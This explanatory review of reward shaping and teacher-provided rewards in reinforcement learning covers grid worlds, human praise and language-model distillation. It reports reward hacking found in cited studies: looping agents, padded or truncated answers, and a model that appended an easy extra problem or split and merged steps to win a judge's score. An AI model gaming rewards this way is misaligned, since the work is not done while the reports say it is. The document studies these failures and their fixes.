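Protecting a learner against bad predictions reduces how much it can benefit from good ones. Golowich and Moitra's learner first explores without trusting the advice, and a parameter sets how much. Reducing this parameter by a factor of 100 makes the guaranteed limit on the loss from exploration ten times smaller when the predictions meet their condition, but makes the limit on the loss ten times larger when the predictions are arbitrary.

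*Unpacking Reward Shaping* allows the teacher to underrate states by up to a factor β. The algorithm multiplies the teacher's values by β and treats the results as upper limits on what each state can be worth. If some values are half what they should be, β has to be at least 2, but this also doubles the limits on all other states, so the algorithm rules out fewer bad ones. The analysis assumes that someone supplies sufficiently accurate values in advance. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (Halconruy, 2025) examines how to learn them instead.

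## How do learners collect the added reward without doing the task?

In the pit corridor, the learner failed because the teacher was mistaken. A learner can also fail when all the teacher's judgements are correct, if it can earn the same advice reward repeatedly. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward while failing at the task the reward was meant to encourage.

Reid found a likely case while testing the penalty schedules. In one variant, the learner received a bonus for choosing the teacher's best action, as well as the usual penalty for choosing the worst. It then improved so slowly that Reid wasn't sure it would ever settle on a policy. Reid guesses that the learner ignored the goal and kept returning to states where it had once chosen the best action by chance. The paper doesn't analyse the failure further, but the corridor suggests an explanation.

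### A bonus pays for extra steps

A bonus for the best action gives the same ranking as a penalty on all the others. The difference is a fixed payment on every step:

$$\text{bonus of } C \text{ for the best action} = C \text{ on every step} - \text{penalty of } C \text{ for any other action}$$

The any-but-best penalty gives a shaped return of J − C × D, the task return minus C for each departure from the teacher's choice. If T is the expected number of steps in an episode and rewards are not discounted, the bonus gives

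$$\text{shaped return} = J - C\,D + C\,T$$

The last term grows with the length of the episode, so the learner has a reason to delay the end.

Suppose the learner in the corridor receives 10 for each move to the right. Stepping left from cell 3 earns −1, and stepping back right from cell 2 earns −1 + 10 = 9. The learner is then back in cell 3 with 8 more than it had before. It can repeat these two steps indefinitely, whereas moving into the goal earns 10 once and then nothing more.

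| Advice, with C = 10 | Straight walk from cell 0 | Same walk with one extra lap |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −5 |
| Penalty for any action but the best | −3 | −15 |
| Bonus for the best action | 37 | 45 |
| Bonus for the best, penalty for the worst | 37 | 35 |

The last row is closest to Reid's variant. It makes the lap unprofitable because going left is the worst action in cell 3 and now reduces the reward by another 10. This fully protects the learner in the corridor, where going left is the only way back.

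Reid's hunter moves in four directions, so it has more ways to return to a cell it has just left. Suppose the prey is above the hunter and to its right, and the teacher ranks up as the best move. In the next cell, moving down and moving left are about equally bad, so small errors in the teacher's table determine which one ranks last. If moving left ranks last, the hunter can step down without a penalty and then collect the bonus for going up again. With a bonus of 10, each lap earns 8, as in the corridor. The prey's own movement would make the laps less regular, but the hunter needs only a few places where it can undo a good move without a penalty.

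Without discounting, a profitable loop also keeps the values in the learner's table from converging. Each lap raises the values of the moves in the loop, which makes the learner favor another lap, and the values can grow without limit. That would fit Reid's suspicion that learning never converged. This is an inference from the reward formula, because Reid doesn't report the size of the bonus or describe the hunter's routes.

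### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known example is from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In an early version, the program earned extra reward for riding towards the goal but lost nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal.

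Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of this kind to added rewards that are not changes in potential. If the reward for getting closer were a change in potential, the learner would lose it again by riding away, apart from the effect of discounting.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) compared the two kinds of reward directly in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They trained agents to cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. A line of wall or lava with a single opening blocked the way. The agents saw only a small area around themselves and had no memory. Some received the change in a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal. Others received that change only when it was positive, which is essentially the bicycle's reward.

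None of the 20 runs with the positive-only bonus learned the task. When the agents always chose their preferred action, they looped in almost every episode. An agent moving back and forth between two cells earns at most about 0.118 per lap, and each lap takes six actions because the agent has to turn around twice. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating this forever is worth up to about 2. Reaching the goal earns less than 1 in task reward, plus at most about 1 in bonuses along the way, so a loop can be worth more than finishing. Early in training, these agents also died in the lava less often than any others, presumably because they were looping somewhere safe.

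Reward functions written by language models can have the same flaw. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model wrote extra rewards for a grid task where an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of the functions gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. Agents without any extra reward completed it 2.3% of the time, and those trained with a reward function written by people completed it 100% of the time.

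### Positive circuits in rewards from people

Human teachers tend to give more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked back at earlier experiments in which people had trained programs to play Tetris or drive the car in Mountain Car. Of the 46 trainers, including eight whose Tetris programs could barely play, 45 had given more reward than punishment and one had given equal amounts.

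A program trained this way will often find a loop in which the rewards add up to a positive total, which Knox and Stone call a *positive circuit*. If rewards are not discounted, repeating the loop forever is worth an infinite amount, which is more than any finite reward at the goal. Discounting only partly solves the problem, because a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is still worth about 50 when the discount factor is 0.99.

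One experiment tested this with trainers recruited online and a simulated robot in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. The trainers pressed one key to reward the robot and another to punish it. The program learned to predict their reward for each action and planned its moves to maximise the predicted total. The task itself gave no reward, so the program relied only on the trainers' judgements.

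Each of the 42 trainers worked with one of five discount factors, from 0 to 1. The robots' success fell as the discount factor rose, and the difference between 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance. In 35 of the 42 cases (83%), the learned rewards contained at least one positive circuit. (The paper's overview gives 86.6%, which doesn't match this count.) Robots that never reached the goal had generally received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than successful ones with the same discount factor.

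Some trainers noticed that praise wasn't working and adapted. One, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key had any effect. With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more punishment than reward. But half of all the trainers who mainly punished still created a positive circuit.

In a separate test, Knox and Stone took 19 reward models that people had already trained in Mountain Car and used each one at many discount factors, keeping the rewards the same. With no discounting, all 19 led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. As the programs became worse at the task, they generally collected more of the predicted human reward. The trainers had worked with programs that considered only immediate reward, so they couldn't adapt to a more far-sighted learner. The grid experiment doesn't have this weakness, and its results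 support the same conclusion.

### Short-sighted learners and tasks without an end

One remedy is to make the learner short-sighted by lowering its discount factor. At 0, it chooses the action with the highest predicted immediate reward, so the later rewards from a loop don't affect its choice. In the corridor with a bonus of 10 for going right, finishing is better than looping only if the discount factor is below about 0.69.

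Making the robot short-sighted worked well in the grid, but the trainer has to teach it every move because it learns what to do in each cell without learning where it is going.

The other remedy is to remove the end of the episode. Knox and Stone changed the grid so that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start, and the program treated everything as one continuous task. Reaching the goal therefore no longer ended the praise. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to the reward at every step also raises every policy's discounted return equally, so a generally positive trainer no longer gives the learner a reason to delay.

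In the corridor, four steps to the right now earn 9 + 9 + 9 + 10 = 37 before the learner starts again from cell 0, an average of 9.25 per step. The loop between cells 2 and 3 earns an average of 4 per step, so a far-sighted learner will keep walking to the goal.

With 107 new trainers, the robots in the continuous task did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, but those with higher discount factors had learned more about the task. Knox and Stone tested the robots that had mastered the route by blocking it near the goal. Nine of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values.

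But these results depended on a program that could update its estimates for all 30 cells many times between moves. Larger tasks have too many states for that. When Knox and Stone used a program that mainly updated states close to the robot, success in the continuous task fell sharply, and the median number of steps before the robot first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250.

They suspect that the trainers' positive rewards caused this problem too. All the estimates start at zero, so praise raises the values of the cells near the robot, while distant cells stay at zero because the program hasn't evaluated them. The robot then tends to stay where it has already been praised. This explanation is very close to Reid's guess about the hunter. The problem can occur even without a loop that gains reward in the long run.

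But better planning doesn't always help. In another experiment, Knox and Stone made episodes end again and added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. The program that updated only nearby states was now more likely to reach the goal at least ten times than the one that planned almost perfectly. Knox and Stone think the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits. The groups had only 14 and 16 trainers, but the result makes sense because a learner that is worse at maximising reward may do more of the task when the reward favours the wrong behaviour.

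### What people mean by praise

Trainers who reward a loop probably don't think of praise as something to accumulate. Ho, Littman and colleagues tested this in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* in 2015 by asking people to train virtual dogs. Each dog had to reach a house by following a path around a garden. After each move, the trainer chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with doing nothing in the middle.

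In the first experiment, 39 people saw every possible move once, in random order and with a different dog each time. Ho and colleagues then added up each person's responses along one loop, in which a dog would follow the path for three steps, cut through the garden and return to where it began. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Each move was scored from −1 to 1, and the total for the six moves averaged 1.20.

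Ninety-two percent of these people said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, so they hadn't assumed that dogs are indifferent to future treats. Their answer implies that a dog seeking as much praise as possible would take the loop.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to communicate. "Good dog" means that the last move was correct, and the dog is supposed to remember this and do the same next time, not go back and repeat the move for another treat. Of the 39 people, 34 fell into two clear groups. About half of the 34 responded in this way, praising correct moves and punishing incorrect ones. The others praised almost any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house. Only one of the 39 gave feedback that would have suited a dog trying to maximise its total reward.

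Praise for staying on the path creates even easier loops, because a dog can walk back and forth. It would also make removing the end of the episode a less effective remedy. If a teacher in the continuous corridor gave a reward of 10 for a step in either direction, the learner would get 9 per step by walking back and forth, almost as much as the 9.25 for going to the goal.

In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance and appeared to improve, but on the last day it took the loop. Of the 37 people, 24 gave the loop a positive total, and the average fell to 0.67. People had gradually reduced their praise for correct moves as the dog seemed to learn, which lowered the loop's total but usually left it positive. Because the dog never responded to the feedback, people had no chance to discover, as some of Knox and Stone's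 trainers did, that praise could backfire.

Short-sighted learning suits human trainers because a learner with a discount factor of 0 treats each reward as feedback on its last action, which is how most people seem to mean it. If a designer instead designs the learner to maximise the sum of these rewards, it can collect them without doing the task.

### Ending the episode to escape penalties

Positive rewards can encourage a learner to delay ending the episode. Knox and Stone rejected using only negative rewards as a solution because it works only if every way of ending the episode is a success. Otherwise, a learner that receives a negative reward at every step may do best by failing quickly.

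When the teacher is right, Reid's penalties leave the best policy unchanged, but a beginner makes many mistakes. In the earlier corridor with the pit, where falling in earns −15, suppose the teacher now correctly prefers going right in every cell. The learner is in cell 1 and so far moves at random. The table gives the expected return for each first action if the learner keeps moving at random afterwards.

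| First action in cell 1 | Without advice | With a penalty of 10 for any action but the best |
|---|---|---|
| Left, into the pit | −15 | −25 |
| Stay | −15.75 | −55.75 |
| Right | −13.5 | −53.5 |

Going right already looks best without advice, and the penalty makes the pit look best by a wide margin, even though stepping into it is also penalised. The learner loses 25 at once by stepping in, but staying in the corridor means many more random moves, most of them penalised.

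The best policy still goes right, with a return of −2. But a learner that estimates the value of actions under its current behaviour, as SARSA does, may start jumping into the pit before it has learned this. Once it does this in most episodes, it will rarely reach the cells where it could learn to do better. Q-learning is less vulnerable because it updates towards the value of the best next action.

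Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found both delay and early escape in a type of imitation learning that trains a classifier to tell the learner's moves from an expert's. The classifier estimates the probability, D, that a move came from the expert, and the learner is rewarded for moves with a high D. Designers have turned D into a reward in several ways, and the choice affects whether the learner gains more reward by prolonging the episode or by ending it early.

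One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so a learner can earn more by delaying the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48 for these moves and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 0.77. A learner that goes back to the first state once before finishing earns nothing for the backward step but collects the 0.30 twice, for a total of about 1.06.

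They also tested this reward on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible or push one block next to another. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the learner failed completely.

The same bias can make a learner look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues tested a one-legged hopping robot whose episode ends when it falls. They gave it a classifier that had learned nothing and always output D = 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score because staying upright longer earned it more reward.

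Another choice, log D, is never positive, so it encourages learners to end the episode early. A third, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but it tends to be negative early in training because the classifier can easily tell the learner's moves from the expert's. If D is 0.1, for example, each step earns about −2.2. The reward is zero once the episode ends, so learners often ended it early instead of trying to imitate the expert.

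The underlying problem is that giving zero reward after an episode ends discourages ending it when the learner expects positive rewards and encourages ending it when the learner expects negative ones. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore have the classifier score the state after the end as well. If the expert never falls over, the classifier learns to associate this state with the learner, and the reward there becomes negative too. At −2.2 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, ending the episode would then be worth about −218, so the learner could no longer escape negative rewards by ending it.

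With the new treatment of the final state, the algorithm quickly learned the robot-arm tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations. The algorithm as printed also uses the reward that can be positive or negative, so the new treatment may not explain all of the improvement. Both failures have counterparts in text, where language models pad their answers or cut them short.

### A reward for stepping into lava

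Potential-based shaping prevents learners from gaining reward through loops or escapes in the long run, but the reward for a single step can still be misleading. Khabibullaev and Dandekar examined this in a grid with lava, which ends the episode with a task reward of 0.

The potentials were negative distances, scaled to −1 at the start and rising towards 0 at the goal. Lava, as a terminal state, also had a potential of 0. A learner that stepped into lava therefore immediately earned as much advice reward as it would have earned over the rest of the route to the goal. Halfway along the route, with the straight-line potential, stepping into lava earned about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12.

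The discounted advice adds up to the same amount whether the episode ends in lava or at the goal, so lava never becomes the best choice. But an agent that has never reached the goal has not yet learned about the reward it loses by ending in lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that shaping would increase deaths early in training.

The agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 3 million steps per run. There were 160 runs across both grids, ten for each condition. Some agents saw an area of 7 by 7 cells and others 5 by 5. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. The table shows the share of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps that ended in lava, and the success rate at the end of training.

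| Potential | Early deaths, 7×7 view | Early deaths, 5×5 view | Final success, 7×7 view | Final success, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 18.7% | 76% | 71% |
| Shortest path | 28.9% | 43.0% | 93% | 89% |
| Straight line | 53.3% | 58.2% | 61% | 71% |

Deaths rose as predicted, though the experimenters had not preregistered the comparison of death rates. The straight-line potential was probably more dangerous because it also ignores obstacles, so it draws agents towards the lava when the opening is elsewhere.

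The registered comparisons concerned learning speed. The shortest-path potential sped up learning with both views, although the evidence was borderline for the larger view. The straight-line potential made no clear difference. Agents without advice usually failed because they couldn't find the opening, and the shortest path leads through it. Faster learning may well be worth some extra deaths in a simulation, but it might not be with a real robot.

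Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the straight-line potential in cells next to the lava, as a warning. This made no measurable difference to learning, and early deaths stayed at 56%. The formula suggests that a lower potential makes entering those cells less attractive, but makes stepping from them into the lava earn even more, because the potential then rises to 0 from a lower value. The warning also applied to the only safe route, because the opening is next to lava.

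Adding 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states would turn the reward for stepping into lava into a penalty, but it would also make the last step to the goal less attractive. The study tested this change only on the grid with a wall, where the problem was loops. With the smaller view, three of the ten agents trained with the shortest-path potential never learned to reach the goal and looped until the 324-step time limit.

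The negative potential seemed a likely cause. Standing still earned a small positive reward at every step, as in the corridor with a potential of −10, and here the reward was larger further from the goal. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time had a higher undiscounted total than episodes that reached the goal. Adding 1 to the potential made the reward for standing still negative, but two of ten agents still never learned, whereas all ten learned without advice. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that agents with such a small view may struggle to estimate values that depend on their position in the whole grid, but they didn't test this.

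## Does the same happen when the teacher scores a language model?

Language models can also earn a teacher's reward without doing the task. In most known cases, the model changes how long its answers are or how it divides them into steps. Models seldom earn the reward by repeating a cycle of actions.

The parts of the problem correspond closely to those of a grid world. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, describe the standard way to treat writing as reinforcement learning:

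| Part | In the corridor | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The learner's cell | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | Left, stay or right | The next token |
| Task reward | −1 per step until the goal | Usually 0 until the end, then a check of the final answer |
| End of the episode | Reaching the goal | A stopping token or the length limit |
| Discount factor | 1 | Usually 1 |

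An answer to a maths problem can run to thousands of tokens before the final check, but a teacher can score every token or every reasoning step. Some methods treat a whole reasoning step as one action.

### A score for every token

In *on-policy distillation*, the learner writes an answer and a teacher model reads it. For each token, the training program compares the probability that the teacher would have written it at that point, π_T, with the learner's own probability, π:

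$$\log \pi_T(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the learner gives it 0.3, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the learner 0.5, the score is about −2.3. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The method spread quickly. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers used it. In its basic form, the advice term is the whole reward, so nothing checks whether the answer is right.

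### When the score is an advantage

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this log-ratio an advantage in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* and use it as one in their training formula. Whether it is an advantage depends on how the teacher was produced.

Suppose the teacher is the best possible policy for a reward that includes a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Kwon and colleagues use this assumption to extract values from a language model. It implies that

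$$\beta \log \pi_T(a \mid s) = Q_T(s,a) - V_T(s)$$

where β sets the size of the bonus and V_T is the softened maximum they use as the teacher's value. The teacher's log-probability is then its advantage, up to a scale. If the teacher instead started as an earlier model, π₀, and its training penalised it for moving away from that model, the advantage is β log(π_T/π₀).

On-policy distillation subtracts the learner's log-probability, so its score matches this advantage only if the learner is the model the teacher was trained from. Even then, the two match only at the start of training, because the learner changes as it trains.

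Li and colleagues tested a teacher and learner that come close to this case. The learner was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and the teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning on maths. The learner closed more than 80% of the gap between them. When a 7-billion-parameter model from the learner's family taught it instead, it didn't improve, although this teacher was slightly better at maths.

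The log-ratio equals the learner's own advantage only in the trivial case where the two models agree. An advantage compares an action with the policy's usual behaviour, so it averages zero over the policy's own choices. Suppose the learner picks either of two tokens with probability 0.5, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The scores are 0.59 and −1.61, which average −0.51. The average score is never positive, and it is zero only when the learner's probabilities equal the teacher's. The learner therefore gets the best average score for each token by copying the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right.

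Li and colleagues showed the consequence by reversing the roles. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had the extra reinforcement learning, using its own earlier version as the teacher. The learner fell almost exactly to its level before the extra reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the learner did at the start. The score rewarded agreement with an older way of reasoning, and the larger teacher's better test result did not make its preferences more useful.

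### Padding and stopping early

Wang and colleagues found two ways the average score can rise while accuracy falls. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters on maths problems, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. The teachers had 1.7 or 4 billion parameters.

In the first failure, the learner's answers kept getting longer. This was worst with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a learner already trained for conversation. That learner's answers grew until they hit the length limit, often before it had given a final answer.

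Wang and colleagues attribute this to training on the average of the scores over an answer. Suppose a wrong answer has 200 tokens with an average score of −0.5. If the learner adds 1,800 filler tokens that score 0, the total score stays at −100, but the average penalty per token falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

In the second failure, the opposite of the first, a learner without conversational training, paired with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, ended up writing only a short, safe opening. The opening scores well because it restates the problem much as the teacher would, whereas the two models are more likely to differ on the reasoning that follows. If 20 tokens of introduction score an average of 0.1 each and 180 tokens of reasoning average −0.2, the full answer averages −0.17, so the learner gets a higher average by stopping after the introduction.

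Padding resembles the delays that a bonus caused in grid worlds, and stopping early resembles the jump into the pit. Averaging can't fully explain these behaviours, because the training formula adjusts each token using only that token's score, so adding filler doesn't reward the tokens before it. Filler can weaken the correction to a wrong answer, which explains why long wrong answers persist but not why the learner starts writing them. Early stopping is also puzzling because the stopping token receives its own score, which should be very low if the teacher would have continued.

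Wang and colleagues tried two fixes that reduce extreme scores. *Clipping* sets any score beyond a fixed upper or lower limit to that limit. *Log compression* replaces a score x with log(1 + |x|) and keeps the sign of x, so −10 becomes about −2.4 while −0.1 hardly changes. The table shows the average accuracy over seven maths benchmarks for the learner without conversational training.

| Teacher | Original scores | Clipping | Log compression |
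|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 28.1% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| 4 billion parameters | 26.7% | 28.1% | 26.8% |

When rewarded only for correct final answers, the same learner reached 22.4% with GRPO, a common algorithm that generates several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. So even the unrepaired scores were more useful than answer checks alone.

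Clipping worked better with the larger teacher. Wang and colleagues suggest that this teacher's extreme scores mixed real corrections with mere differences between the models, and that clipping removed more of the latter. Both repairs make it less likely that a few tokens with huge scores will dominate an update, but neither removes the effect of averaging over a longer answer.

### Two tokens that both mean "stop"

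Some answers become longer for a simpler reason. A language model ends its answer with a special token, and many model families have more than one, typically one for the end of a document and another for the end of a turn in a conversation. A model trained only to continue text tends to use the first, and later conversational training teaches it to use the second.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, found that on-policy distillation can be ruined when the learner and teacher end their answers with different tokens. Their main learner was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no conversational training, and the teacher was Qwen3-4B, which did. Suppose the learner gives the document token a probability of 0.8 and ends its answer with it. The teacher is also likely to stop there, but it gives 0.9 to the conversation token and only 0.001 to the document token. The learner's score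 for stopping is then log(0.001/0.8), or about −6.7.

In the experiment, the learner's probability for its own stopping token fell from about 0.8 to near zero, and many answers ran to the length limit. The learner couldn't easily switch to the teacher's stopping token because it gave that token a probability of about one in 100 billion, so it almost never sampled the token and received almost no advice about it.

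Many of these answers gave the correct result early on and then repeated themselves. The learner had been penalised for a correct action. It had not found a strategy that increased its reward, although the repetition looks like deliberate padding. The any-but-best schedule also penalises a correct move when two moves are equally good and the teacher's program always picks the same one.

Letting either token end the answer made almost no difference, because the scores stayed the same. Adding up the probabilities of the stopping tokens and treating them as a single action did help. In the example, the learner's probability of stopping is still about 0.8, but the teacher's is now 0.901, so the score for stopping becomes about +0.12.

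This repair made answers much shorter in Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, although Llama's were still much longer than the teacher's. The two Gemma models have the same stopping tokens in their settings but assign higher probability to different ones, so comparing the settings would not have revealed the problem.

The mismatch doesn't explain every case. In another model family, K2-Horizon, a learner picked up the teacher's stopping token and later almost stopped using either that token or its own. Merging the tokens made this decline more gradual but didn't prevent it, and Yang and colleagues leave its cause open. The mismatch also doesn't readily explain the worst padding that Wang and colleagues saw, because both models in that case had conversational training.

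Yang and colleagues also identify a bias towards continuing that remains after the repair. Continuing adds tokens on which the models may disagree, and because the average score can't be positive, those disagreements count against continuing. An update that uses only the current token's score ignores these disagreements, so it favours stopping less than it should. This is consistent with the temporary growth in length that the researchers still saw early in training.

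### Far into the learner's own text

The teacher has to score text that it didn't write. At the start of an answer, its input is little more than the problem, but after thousands of tokens it is scoring the next word of an argument that it might never have produced. Fachantidis and colleagues warned that a teacher's estimates are accurate only if the learner goes on to behave like the teacher, and that warning applies here.

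Li and colleagues measured how useful the teacher remains as the learner's answer gets longer. They took the learner's answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at different points and let the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the learner's. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 2 points higher.

This probably overstates the problem for ordinary answers. The learner is often stuck when an answer runs past 16,000 tokens, and a teacher that can't rescue such an answer may still recognise a bad next token. But the training runs also showed problems with long answers. Li and colleagues trained one pair of models with six different length limits. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results, while very short answers offered too few tokens to learn from. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became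 unstable late on. In the 15,000-token run, the learner's choices became erratic first at the end of its answers, then progressively earlier.

A shorter limit is the simplest fix, but it doesn't suit tasks that need long answers. Li and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the learner on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before distillation. The learner then wrote text more like the teacher's own, and it outperformed a learner without this preparation throughout training.

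A large difference between teacher and learner can make the scores misleading even in shorter answers. Wang and colleagues found that their strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, gave the learner's wrong answers a higher average score than its correct ones. This teacher was the least helpful to the learner without conversational training. The paper's text puts that learner's accuracy on a 2025 maths competition near 2%, but the results table gives 9.4%, or 13.5% with clipping. A learner with conversational training did better on the same competition with this teacher than with the smaller one, scoring 37.5% against 32.5%.

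A teacher whose scores favour correct answers can still fail to help. Li and colleagues' unhelpful 7-billion-parameter teacher ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 75% of the time, slightly more often than the teacher that helped. Li and colleagues suspect that the unhelpful teacher's corrections to individual tokens partly cancelled each other out, but they haven't tested this.

They found that a similar way of reasoning mattered more. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned more from a 4-billion-parameter teacher that had gone straight from basic training to reinforcement learning than from the conversational Qwen3-4B. However, Yang and colleagues later found the mismatched stopping tokens in the pairing with Qwen3-4B, so some of the difference may have come from those.

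### Scores for reasoning steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. Some estimate whether the step is correct, and others estimate how likely the solution is to succeed from that point. Only the second kind resembles a value function, because a step can be correct without making success likely.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge each step of a solution without giving it the correct answers. In the best version, a larger model checked every solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became the training label. They then used the judge to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The learner found a different way to exploit each of several reward formulas.

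When the reward was only the judge's final verdict, the learner began adding to its answers a second problem that it could already solve. The judge graded the added problem and gave full marks. With two versions of the judge, the reward reached its maximum of 1 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.

Another formula gave 60% of the reward for the final verdict and 40% for the share of correct steps:

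$$0.4 \times \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{all steps}} + 0.6 \times \text{final verdict}$$

The learner responded by dividing simple operations into more steps. A failed solution with one mistake in five steps earns 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the learner splits the four correct steps into 19 and still makes the one mistake, it earns 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270.

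A third formula, taken from earlier work, divides each step's reward by the number of steps. With this formula, the learner put its whole solution into a single step. Five correct steps earn 0.2 each and one correct step earns 1, so the totals are equal, but the formula compares each step with the average step across all the solutions to the problem. If that average is 0.25, each of the five steps falls short by 0.05, or 0.25 in total, while the single step exceeds the average by 0.75. The judge also tended to mark the first part of a merged step as correct, which could hide mistakes further on.

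A strict format stopped the added problems. The learner received no reward unless its response contained one answer section and one final result, with nothing after it. Rahman and colleagues describe the changes in step count as failures of formulas that did not penalise the number of steps. The simplest way to avoid these changes was to ignore the judgements of individual steps and use only the final verdict.

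With the strict format and the final verdict alone, the learner averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when it was trained with checks against the correct answers. Some of these benchmarks are small, and on two of them the learner led by only one problem out of 30. But it was also ahead on all six when it attempted every problem 16 times, so the advantage is probably real. The advantage depended on the judge writing out its reasoning for each step. With a judge that gave only step verdicts and a final verdict, the learner averaged 44.1%, about the same as with the answer checks.

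The step judgements did help in one formula, which reinforced only the correct steps in solutions with above-average rewards and discouraged only the incorrect steps in the others. With this formula, the learner scored 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% with the final verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, the learner wrote such long solutions that the judge missed most of the mistakes.

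### The weakest step and the first error

Sums and averages let good steps make up for a bad one. *Min-form credit* avoids this by giving a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, for a sum of 2.9 and a minimum of 0.2. Ten more trivial steps that score 0.9 each raise the sum to 11.9 but leave the minimum at 0.2, so the learner gains nothing from them under min-form credit.

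Using the minimum step score is less effective when the model merges steps. A solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of receiving a low score, and if the judge looks mainly at the beginning of a merged step, a later mistake may not lower the score. Also, if the judge wrongly gives one step of a correct solution a low score, that becomes the score for the whole solution. Min-form credit therefore still needs a fixed way to divide the answer into steps and a fairly reliable judge.

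Mathematical proofs written for the proof checker Lean come close to meeting both needs. Lean's grammar divides a proof into steps, called tactics, and Lean checks each one. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use these checks as a teacher. In a failed proof, they give one reward to the tactics before the first error and another to the tactic with the error and everything after it. The learner therefore can't make up for a mistake with valid steps later. They also apply a tactic's reward only to its first token, so a longer tactic doesn't count for more.

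One 7-billion-parameter prover improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a benchmark of formal maths problems, with 64 attempts per problem. On the harder ProofNet it stayed at about 19%. These figures compare the prover before and after training, so they include any gain from the whole-proof check. Kim and Yun report that the tactic rewards did better than the whole-proof check alone in most settings.

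Lean rejects invalid tactics but accepts pointless ones, so a learner that maximised the total reward might add harmless tactics to a proof it couldn't finish. Kim and Yun tried adding up the rewards over later tactics but found that it made training unstable, so they credit each tactic only with its own reward.

### Rewards for progress

A teacher can also reward a step for how much it changes the chance of success. If a solution has a 40% chance before a step and 70% after it, the step earns 0.3. A trivial step doesn't change the chance, so it earns nothing, and splitting a useful step in two divides the same total reward between the parts. As in the corridor example, the reward is the change in value, but here the value is the probability of success.

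*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this for language models that act in simulated environments, such as a household or an online shop. It runs the same task several times and groups the moments at which the model sees the same thing. The average result from each group is that state's potential, so the method can use successful runs to help judge actions in failed ones.

In one household task, the model had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. Two runs reached the closed cabinet but eventually failed. In one, the model opened the cabinet, which was useful, and in the other it pointlessly went to the cabinet again. A method based only on how each run ended would treat both actions as equally bad. The potentials gave more credit for opening the cabinet.

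Zheng and colleagues report strong results overall. But they state that their method isn't guaranteed to preserve the original best policy, because it rescales the changes in potential within each group and uses them to adjust the policy directly instead of adding them to the reward.

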